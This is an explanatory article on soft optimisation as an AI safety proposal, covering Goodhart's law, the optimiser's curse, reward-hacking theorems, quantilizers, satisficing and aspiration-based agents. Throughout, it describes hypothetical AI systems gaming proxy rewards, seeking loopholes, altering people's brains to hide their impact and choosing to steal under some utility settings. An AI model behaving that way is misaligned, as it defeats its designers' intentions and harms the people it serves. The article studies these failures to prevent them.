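# Soft optimisation: limiting how hard an AI pursues its objective, and whether what was intended still comes about

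## Why pursuing an imperfect objective to the limit leads to extreme outcomes

Soft optimisation is a family of AI safety proposals for limiting how hard a system pursues its objective. Many AI systems try to raise a number, such as the points in a game or the rating that people would probably give an answer. The number stands in for something that people want but cannot fully write down. Raising it a little usually does roughly what the designers hoped, but raising it as far as possible may lead to something nobody wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the race track.

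An obvious remedy is to stop optimising earlier. A system could settle for a good enough score, choose at random among the better of its ordinary options, or incur a penalty for behaving unusually. Whether any of these would produce what the designers intended depends on what goes wrong at the highest scores.

Suppose a school's governors want pupils to learn, which includes much that they have never written down, such as being able to use a fact outside an examination. This learning is the intended target. The governors can measure test scores, and once they judge teachers by those scores, the scores become a proxy objective, the measurable stand-in that somebody actually pursues. Teachers can raise scores in different ways. If they teach the subject better, learning and scores rise together. If they drill examination technique, scores rise more than learning does. If they alter the marks,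 scores rise without any learning. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use both the drilling and the altered marks as examples of a measure that no longer serves its purpose.

Altering the marks is the best of these plans if judged by the proxy objective alone. Hard optimisation means choosing whichever option scores highest on the proxy objective, out of all the options the system can find, so a hard optimiser in the teacher's place would alter the marks as soon as it found out how. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy objective to stop tracking the intended target once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when somebody starts using it for control.

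### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased and no one is cheating.

Suppose two options are both worth exactly 0, and each is measured independently, with an equal chance of reading one point too high or one point too low. Each measurement is right on average. If the option with the higher reading is chosen, its reading is +1 three times out of four, because at least one measurement comes out high, and −1 one time out of four, when both come out low. The chosen option's reading therefore averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, even though its true value is 0.

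The average overestimate of the chosen option keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly. If the errors follow a bell curve and the options are all equally good, it is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, according to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. For thirty options it is about two standard deviations, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

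The option with the highest estimate is overestimated by zero or more on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, and that error averages zero.

Two things weaken the curse. If the errors move together, selection has less to exploit: in the example with two options, readings that always err in the same direction leave the winner's average at 0. And if the options really differ a lot, the best one tends to win on merit. (Smith and Winkler got their simulated numbers for this second effect wrong, and said so in a 2007 correction, but the pattern survived.)

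The effect can be large in practice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) examined algorithms that match refugees to places to live. Evaluations that relied on a predictive model showed gains of around 60 per cent even when the true effect was zero. Published studies in the field had reported improvements of 22 to 75 per cent.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

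Someone who expected 1.54 and got 0 will be disappointed, but did not make a bad choice if every other option was also worth 0. Distinguishing the ways a proxy can diverge from its target helps show when optimisation does harm. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes four such ways and illustrates them all with basketball, where height is a rough proxy for ability.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the target. Height, for example, is a proxy for basketball ability, but when Garrabrant wrote, the best professional was six feet three, and a random seven-footer would probably have played worse.

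In extremal Goodhart, very high values of the proxy occur only in unusual circumstances where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached eight feet eleven because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone pursues a goal by changing something that is correlated with it but does not cause it, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller.

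Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, who makes the proxy look good because someone is selecting on it. An example is aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height because teams select for height.

All four depend on how much optimisation there is, though in different ways. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that the four tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation grows: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. This order is their judgement rather than a measured law, but the mechanisms make it reasonable.

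The regressional gap exists from the start and widens with every option added. Garrabrant nonetheless considered it the most benign of the four, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet when nothing else is wrong. Suppose true values and errors both follow bell curves of equal spread around zero. An option that scores 2 is then worth 1 on average, and an option that scores 4 is worth 2. The score is twice the average true value, so a higher score is still better. A statistician who knows both spreads can correct the overestimate with Bayes' rule.

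That reassuring result depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* analyses the same simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, and varies the shape of the error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law stays weak. If very large errors are common enough (if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so a higher score is a sign of a worse option. Even plain noise can therefore make hard optimisation counterproductive, and it is difficult to know how thick the error's tail is before a very large error has occurred.

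Causal failures can also grow with effort. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who sites windmills using a model of wind speed. A few windmills don't change the wind, but a great many in one area slow it enough to invalidate the model, even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly. In learned systems, the mistake can be more ordinary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a model that scores answers and has learned to favour long ones, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

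Extremal Goodhart is the variant of Goodhart's law most closely tied to the idea of a limit. In Garrabrant's geometrical picture, options are points in a round cloud, cut off at a fixed distance from the centre, and proxy and target are correlated inside it. Someone who draws a handful of points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will usually get a good target value too. With more draws, both keep improving for a while. After enormously many draws, the search reaches the point on the edge of the cloud where the proxy is as large as the boundary permits. The correlation need not hold there, and the earlier improvement would have given little warning of this.

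Adversarial failures are even harder to foresee, because an adversary benefits from waiting until testing is over to act. The adversary can also come from within the search. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a rich enough space of options will include some that are strategies for gaming the search. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models that could.

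### Three outputs

A small example from the economist Joshua Gans's *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the extremal case exact. In it, a language model can respond to a request with one of three outputs, A, B or C.

| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

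The intended target is true acceptability, the probability that the output is what the user wanted. Gans builds an imperfect proxy for it, a score that is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious component, on which A gets 0.2, B gets 0.3 and C gets 1.0. C is like a rare, poor answer that the scoring model rates very highly.

The column of base probabilities is the base distribution. It shows how often each option would turn up in ordinary behaviour, before anyone selects for a high score. Here, ordinary behaviour is what the untuned model does. In other settings, it might be what competent people do on the same task. Machine learning researchers usually call the base distribution a base policy or reference policy. A base distribution can include bad options. This one includes C, but with a probability of only one in fifty.

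Left to its ordinary behaviour, the model achieves an average true acceptability of

0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743.

Hard optimisation gives output C every time, because C has the highest of the three proxy scores, at 0.64. True acceptability falls to 0.4. A system that pursued the intended target directly would give A every time and reach 0.9. Compared with always giving A, hard optimisation gains 0.02 in proxy score and loses 0.5 in true acceptability.

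Gans notes that the proxy score correlates positively with true acceptability under the base distribution, and with these numbers the correlation is about 0.88. An engineer who tested the score on ordinary outputs beforehand would almost always see A and B, correctly ranked, and would probably approve it.

The number of outputs searched also matters. Someone who draws ten outputs from the base distribution and keeps the highest-scoring one has an 18 per cent chance of drawing C at least once. With a hundred draws, the chance is 87 per cent.

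### When maximising a proxy does harm

Gans chose the numbers to show that this can happen, which leaves open how typical they are. The philosopher Sven Neth addresses this question in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them, perhaps because nobody can measure the rest. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources.

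Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a process maximises the proxy and settles on some state, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value. Suppose one missing feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Using those resources on a feature the proxy does count would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. Originality takes time and adds nothing to the count, so the department ends up publishing many variations of the same paper.

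Whether driving the neglected features to their minimum makes things worse depends on the starting point. Neth gives an example in which true utility is the sum of two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is highest with about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, so total utility is also about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for one that began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

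So some further condition has to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed Compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower limits on features. Neth finds this too weak because it guarantees damage only if some neglected feature can fall far enough, and in the example beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also finds it too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can surely fail in a world where there is a limit to how bad things get.

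Neth replaces it with two conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state has at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, requires that some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and that any feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then makes the world worse than it is today. In the example with happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, while Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each but not if it starts with 2 of each.

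Actual Balance seems a fair description of many real situations, because the present usually contains a good deal of value that no metric records. It is less convincing where things are already so bad that even a lopsided improvement would help. The larger weakness, which Neth acknowledges, is that these results describe where the process ends but not how fast it gets there, so a proxy may do good for a long time first. Neth writes that "Using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard".

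### Why safe proxies are so rare

Designers could avoid these outcomes if they could find a proxy that is simpler than the target and still never misleads. Skalse and colleagues investigated whether such proxies exist in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

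In their household example, a robot can clean three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the designers reward it for the attic and the bedroom but forget the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If they reward only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. Coarse rewards can fail in a similar way. A flat reward of 1 per room is a safe simplification when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the simplification fails, because the flat reward favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

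Almost no simplifications of this sort are safe once policies can involve chance. If the robot can clean the attic with probability one half, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen is no longer safe. That policy earns 0.5 on both measures, while cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one is constant, and so gives no guidance, or both rank all policies in the same order. In the second case, the proxy omits nothing that affects the ranking.

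The argument uses lotteries between two policies. If a true reward and its proxy are an unhackable pair and neither is constant, one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Each lottery tosses a weighted coin at the start and then follows either the best policy or the worst. Any other policy matches one of these lotteries in true reward and one in proxy reward. If the two lotteries differ, say with a 60 per cent chance of the best policy for true reward and 70 per cent for proxy reward, then the lottery with a 65 per cent chance has a higher true reward than that policy and a lower proxy reward. This contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. This version assumes that the system can remember the coin toss, but a geometrical argument gives the same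 conclusion for policies without memory.

The theorem also covers the set of policies that already do well on the proxy and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic, so looking only at either set does not help. Allowing only a finite list of policies does help, because for any such list with at least two policies that really behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

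How worrying this is depends on how one reads the definition of hackability, which is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the system is to find them. The definition also covers behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but well on the true objective, and the paper notes that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. It also says that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. As evidence that hacking does occur, it cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for a range of environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

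The theorem about rewards applies very widely but does not show how much harm follows. Actual Balance, in Neth's argument, implies real harm but holds only in some situations. Neither result establishes how far a system can optimise before problems begin. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who use rewards must either restrict the policies available to the system or limit the optimisation itself. They list quantilizers, which choose at random from the better part of ordinary behaviour, among the alternatives to reward maximisation.

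## What soft optimisation means, and what it is not

Soft optimisation is any rule that limits how strongly a proxy objective influences a system's choice among its options. Some researchers call it mild optimisation. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the usual example, in which a very capable AI is told to paint one car pink. A soft optimiser paints one car and then stops, whereas a system that optimised harder might fill whole galaxies with pink cars.

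An AI whose objective is to maximise the number of pink cars could fill galaxies with them, even though nobody asked for that. So could an AI told to make a single pink car, if it had a little doubt about whether the first one qualified. Yudkowsky locates the difficulty in the word "just". Someone who tells an AI to just paint all the cars pink does not want it to paint everything on Earth in case some of it counts as a car, or to build a second AI that paints the cars and then keeps going.

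Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe the aim as a system that achieves its goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever but not as clever as possible. They find a modest precedent in computer games, where designers often restrict how far ahead a computer opponent searches because its real purpose, to challenge the player without crushing them, is hard to write down as a score.

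### What a definition has to include

A useful definition of soft optimisation has to limit how hard the system selects among its options, so that it does not seek out every loophole in its instructions. Designers also need to be able to adjust the limit, since one that suits painting a car may be too strict for designing a drug. *Other-izing*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes adjustable strength as a desirable feature of any replacement for maximising.

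A definition must also rule out systems that maximise in a less visible place. Suppose a planner accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, but the routine that searches for plans ranks them all and returns the top one. The system then behaves like a hard optimiser, even though the planner would have accepted less. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* raises the same concern about minor parts of a system, such as a process that improves memory efficiency as far as it can. The maximising could also happen outside the system, if it built a helper that optimised harder. Ruling that out requires reflective stability, which means that an agent keeps its way of choosing when it changes itself or builds successors.

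Taylor and colleagues proposed a practical test using environments like classic Atari games, with added glitches that a clever sequence of moves could exploit. To pass, a method would have to score well without using the glitches, so merely playing badly would not be enough.

### Optimisation power in bits

Limiting selection is easier with a unit to measure it in. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) provides one. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and take the logarithm:

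optimisation power = −log₂(fraction of options that do at least as well)

Each extra bit of optimisation halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the best of eight outcomes takes 3 bits, and achieving the second best takes 2, because two of the eight are at least as good. If only one outcome in 1,000 is at least as good, achieving it takes about 10 bits, and if only one in a million is, it takes about 20.

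If some options are more likely than others, the fraction becomes a probability under the base distribution. In Gans's example from the previous section, the untuned model produces output C, the poor answer with the highest proxy score, 2 per cent of the time. Selecting C takes −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits. Selecting A, the answer users would prefer, takes just under 1 bit, because A and C together have a probability of 0.51. In this example, selection improves the output at first but makes it worse after a few more bits.

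The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy applies the same idea to whole policies. As Gillen (2023) explains in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Kosoy measures a policy's intelligence, g, as minus the logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well. Performance is the expected score across a range of environments, so g reflects general competence more than skill at one problem.

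A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of options, in proportion to their probabilities under a base distribution. Gillen equates a quantilizer's g with −log q, provided that the random policies come from that same base distribution. Strictly, −log q is the value for the worst option the quantilizer might pick. Its average result is better, and if scores are evenly spread, g is one bit higher. The approximation is still good enough to use q to control optimisation power, with q = 0.1 corresponding to about 3.3 bits and q = 0.001 to about 10.

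Gillen suggests thinking of a quantilizer with q = 0.001, working from a distribution of human behaviour, as having roughly the intelligence of a one-in-a-thousand person, but warns against trusting this comparison too far. Drawing the random policies from a broader distribution adds a fixed number of bits. For example, if only one random policy in a million is as good as ordinary human behaviour, human behaviour starts at about 20 bits and the same quantilizer reaches about 30.

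So a figure in bits means little unless the base distribution is stated too. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that it is unclear what "a million random tries" would be. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that working out the right default distribution is most of the problem. This is less of a problem for soft optimisation than for a general theory of intelligence, because designers can choose the base distribution, though they have to choose it well. Ten bits of selection among the actions of competent surgeons is very different from ten bits among random movements of a scalpel.

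A measure in bits also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that the second best of three outcomes gets the same credit whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Including the size of these differences is awkward because utilities have no natural zero or unit, and the post ends without a satisfactory measure. A limit in bits therefore restricts selection but does not determine how much harm a given amount of selection will do, because that depends on the proxy.

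Bits also don't measure effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes the power visible in a result from the work that went into finding it. An efficient program might reach 20 bits in a second, when an inefficient one would need a year. Capping a system's computing time therefore limits its optimisation power only until someone finds a faster method.

### Limited tasks and utility ceilings

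An obvious way to stop an AI from painting galaxies is to give it a smaller job. Arbital defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region, with limited time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

Arbital's main example is the sorcerer's apprentice in the Disney film, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Suppose the broomstick only has to find a plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of leaving the cauldron 90 per cent full by one o'clock. This is a task, since extra effort cannot satisfy the rule any better. But it is not soft, because flooding the workshop also satisfies the rule, and nothing stops the broomstick from picking the most extreme plan that qualifies. The reverse case is a factory manager's AI that has the open-ended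 goal of making as many paperclips as possible, but limits its selection by picking plans at random from the better half of what ordinary managers do.

A related idea is to put a ceiling on the utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full enough and 0 if it isn't. Even with this ceiling, the broomstick keeps pouring after the cauldron looks full. An agent that maximises expected utility is then maximising the probability that the cauldron is full, and this probability never reaches exactly 1, because the broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory might be wrong. Each extra bucket of water makes success very slightly more likely.

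The same thing happens with the car. If utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. The gain in expected utility is only 0.0009, but a maximiser chooses the first plan even if it uses a thousand times the resources, because the utility function doesn't take resource use into account. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system instructed to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, which uses everything at its disposal to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty.

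Soft optimisation doesn't require an upper limit on the objective. A trading system could rank trades by profit, which has no upper limit, and still optimise softly by choosing at random from the most profitable tenth of the trades that human traders would ordinarily make.

### Risk aversion

An agent is risk-averse about money if each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have this attitude to resources, so that a misaligned AI would accept a modest, reliable payment over a gamble on seizing power. Its preferred utility function for an AI with wealth w is

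u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means stronger risk aversion. With α = 0.01, a certain $40 has a utility of about 0.33, while a half-chance of $100 has an expected utility of about 0.32. The AI takes the $40, although the gamble is worth $50 on average.

This function has a ceiling of 1. It changes which option the AI ranks highest, but the AI still picks the highest-ranked option. The paper gives an example of how this can go wrong. An AI can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or try to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With α = 0.1, which makes the AI more cautious, cooperating is worth about 0.51 and stealing about 0.63, so it steals. If there were a million ways to steal $10, it would look for the surest one.

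A soft optimiser need not be risk-averse about money. A quantilizer that ranks options by expected dollars places the gamble on $100 above the certain $40. It limits how precisely it aims at the top of that ranking, but the ranking doesn't account for risk.

### Lack of ability

Taylor and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that many AI systems looked soft simply because they were weak, and warned that it would become harder to rely on this weakness as systems improved.

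Consider a program that can examine only ten options and always takes the one with the highest score. Relative to those ten, it exerts about 3.3 bits of selection, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. On faster hardware, the program might examine a million options, and its selection would rise to about 20 bits under the same rule. A quantilizer examining a million options would still choose at random from the best 100,000, so its selection would stay at about 3.3 bits. The first program is weak rather than soft because only its hardware limits its selection, whereas the quantilizer's rule keeps it soft even on fast hardware, when it is no longer weak.

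In the comments on Gillen's post, one commenter noted that a model's limited capacity implicitly restrains what it learns. Gillen replied that he would not want to rely on this without a better formal understanding of it. His caution seems right, since the people who train a model usually want to increase its capacity, and any safety that depended on its limits would disappear if they succeeded.

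### Low impact

A low-impact system is meant to avoid large changes to the world beyond those its goal requires. One method, from Armstrong and Levinstein, compares how a few important features of the world would turn out if the system acted and if it did nothing, then penalises the system for the difference.

The impact penalty is itself a number, and a system can minimise it as hard as it could maximise a score. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that freezes everything within reach so that nothing changes, or that subtly alters people's brains so that nobody notices their cars are pink. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out, because living there would affect the local economy and the operator's career. All these systems score well on low impact, but they are not soft, because they push measured impact as close to zero as they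 can.

A system can also optimise softly and still have an enormous impact. Suppose an AI plans a dam by choosing at random from the better half of the designs that ordinary engineers would produce. It selects very weakly, but the dam will flood a valley whichever design it chooses.

### Combining softness with the other limits

Since these properties are separate, a designer can use several at once. For the pink car, limiting the task means a modest plan is enough, and an impact penalty steers the system away from plans that change much else. If the system also optimises softly, it no longer searches for a strange plan that technically completes the task, or for a flaw in the definition of impact. This only works if the soft rule covers the whole objective, including the penalty. A system that pursued the painting task softly but minimised its impact as hard as possible could still end up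 altering people's brains.

Taylor and colleagues think a superintelligent system would be much easier to use safely if it were mild, low-impact and conservative (staying close to clear examples of what people had asked for). They offer this as a reason for research and have not tested it experimentally. The reasoning is sound, but the limits may fail together, because a system that badly misjudges the consequences of its actions may also misjudge whether the task is complete, how large the impact is and how ordinary the plan is.

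Commenters on Gillen's post disagreed about whether impact penalties deserve an equal place in this combination. One suggested checking whether the objections to impact measures also applied to soft optimisation. Gillen thought most of them did not, apart from a worry about systems drifting off course. In his view, an impact measure is one more part of the objective that designers need to get right, and it treats a particularly bad symptom, whereas soft optimisation removes the cause, the Goodhart effect.

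Gillen's argument is a good one when the harm comes from selection. A hard optimiser with an impact penalty will find the errors in the penalty, and designers can only patch the errors they know about. A soft optimiser puts less pressure on every error, including those nobody has noticed. But "removing" is too strong a word. When another commenter said that the method limits the damage from Goodhart's law but does not eliminate it, Gillen agreed that policies with overestimated value would still have a slight advantage.

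Some harm comes from the behaviour a soft optimiser works from, not from how it selects among actions. If ordinary painters sometimes pour leftover paint into a river, a soft optimiser that works from their behaviour will sometimes do so too, even if its objective contains no error to exploit. A good impact penalty would discourage this, but making the system softer would not, because that would only bring it closer to what painters already do.

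The first commenter had a broader objection, which Gillen accepted. Almost any restraint on a system is the best possible response to some worst case, so designers who show that a restraint is optimal in this sense must also ask whether that worst case resembles the mistakes they are likely to make.

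## Satisficing: settling for enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they have too little time, information and brainpower to compare every option. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of someone who looks for an apartment and stops once one is good enough. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level, and in his account it rises when people find good options easily and falls when they find few.

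The apartment hunter behaves mildly only partly because of her threshold. She also sees apartments in whatever order they come up, nearly all of them are ordinary, and she judges for herself whether one is good enough. An AI system might be able to examine every option before choosing, so it need not stop at an ordinary one. Its threshold also applies to a proxy objective rather than to its designers' own judgement. A threshold works well for saving effort, which is how Simon's satisficers use it, but as a safety property satisficing would have to prevent harm, which is much harder.

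### What a threshold leaves open

Write U(a) for the proxy score of option a, and t for the threshold. A satisficer may choose any option for which

U(a) ≥ t.

The main objection to relying on this rule for safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule excludes only options that score below t.
2. If any option reaches t, the highest-scoring option reaches it too.
3. Where the proxy fails at high scores, the highest-scoring option may be harmful.
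4. So the rule can permit a harmful option, and whether the system picks it depends on how the system breaks ties among the acceptable options.

The first two premises are true by definition, and the third describes the situation that makes soft optimisation worth having. A defender of satisficing can reply that most acceptable options are mild. Even if they are, a satisficer can still flood the workshop, as the broomstick did, unless it breaks ties in a way that usually selects a mild option.

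In Gans's example, a language model has three possible outputs. A, the best, has a true acceptability of 0.9, and C, the worst, has 0.4. Both meet a threshold of 0.6 on the proxy score, and B does not, so the result depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule used to choose between A and C.

| How the system chooses between A and C | Chance of C | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy score | 100% | 0.40 |
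| Fair coin | 50% | 0.65 |
| In proportion to base probabilities | about 4% | 0.88 |

A satisficer that tosses a fair coin does worse than the untuned model, which ignores the proxy and averages 0.743. The rule in the last row does much better because C is rare in ordinary behaviour. It also comes closest to what the apartment hunter does, because a system that draws outputs one at a time from the base distribution and stops at the first acceptable one gets A and C in exactly these proportions.

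Moving the threshold doesn't help, because C scores higher than A and any threshold that accepts A also accepts C. At 0.63 only C qualifies, and at 0.4 all three outputs do. Choosing the easiest acceptable plan isn't reliably safe either, since that plan might be to build a maximiser to carry out the task.

### Aiming at a level

Designers can also give the target an upper limit, so that overshooting counts as failure. In *Aspiration-based designs 2*, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent told to achieve an expected total of at least some value could still maximise it. Their agent instead tries to make the expected total equal a chosen value, called its aspiration. The total can be anything relevant to the task, such as the number of apples in a kitchen or the average temperature of the planet, and they don't assume that more is better. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the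 Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a volunteer project that designs agents of this kind.

An agent can easily achieve a target average through terrible outcomes. If told to restore the pre-industrial climate, it could toss a carefully weighted coin to decide whether to cause an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, and the expected temperature would be exactly right. Heitzig and colleagues propose an algorithm designed to reach the same average through moderate actions. It assumes that the agent has an accurate model of the world and that the task ends after a limited number of steps.

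1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state, and after each action in that state.
2. In its current state, it gives every available action an aspiration. This is the current aspiration if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
3. It picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and another whose aspiration is no lower. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current aspiration.
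4. It acts, observes the new state, and sets a new aspiration there. If the action's aspiration was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new aspiration is a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

In the worked example, a robot shops for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market it must buy either one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its aspiration is 2.5 apples.

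| First action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Aspiration for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. When it reaches the market, its aspiration is 3, so it buys one pack.

It could also take public transport, whose range of 2 to 4 already includes 2.5, a quarter of the way up. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new aspiration is again a quarter of the way up, at 3.75, so it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. If it arrives too late, it goes home with nothing. The expected total is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as before. By contrast, a satisficer that needed at least 2.5 apples could walk to the market and buy six every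 time.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the aspiration whenever the world model is right and the aspiration was achievable at the start. The proof depends on the rescaling in the last step. An action's lowest expected total is the average of the lowest totals in the states it might lead to, plus whatever the agent gains on the way, and its highest is calculated the same way. So if the aspiration in each of those states is a quarter of the way up that state's range, the average of those aspirations plus the gain is a quarter of the way up the action's range.

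The guarantee covers only the average of 2.5 apples, a number the robot never actually brings home. If it chooses between walking and staying at home, it returns with nothing one time in six and with three apples otherwise. If it takes public transport, it returns with nothing a third of the time and with six apples a sixth of the time. This hardly matters to a household that shops every week, but a guarantee about the average gives little reassurance when an action can't be repeated.

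Extreme behaviour can also return partway through a task. When an aspiration lies outside an action's range, the agent moves it to the nearer end of the range. If it then takes that action, it behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. For example, the robot that walks to the market with an aspiration of 3 is minimising apples. Heitzig and colleagues suggest calculating the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones. This seems well worth doing, because the basic version requires the agent to work out what a maximiser would do, even if the agent never acts that way.

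An exact target also requires precision, which can take unusual plans to achieve. The SatisfIA team therefore recommends aiming for a range, such as 19 to 23 apples. A range can still be dangerous if its numbers are too large, just as an agent that aims to make exactly a trillion paperclips could do enormous damage without trying to make more.

### Keeping several criteria apart

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities without adding them up. The designers specify a set of acceptable combinations, called the aspiration set, and the agent must act so that its expected totals fall within it. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

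If the measures were added together, a large gain on one could make up for a failure on another. A shopping agent that maximised pieces of fruit minus euros spent would prefer 1,000 pieces for €900, which score 100, to ten pieces for €9, which score 1. The aspiration set rejects the larger purchase because it isn't ten pieces. Designers can also set separate limits on probabilities, such as at least a 95 per cent chance that a parcel arrives and at most a 1 per cent chance that the robot breaks something. A better chance of delivery would then not make up for a risk of breakage above 1 per cent.

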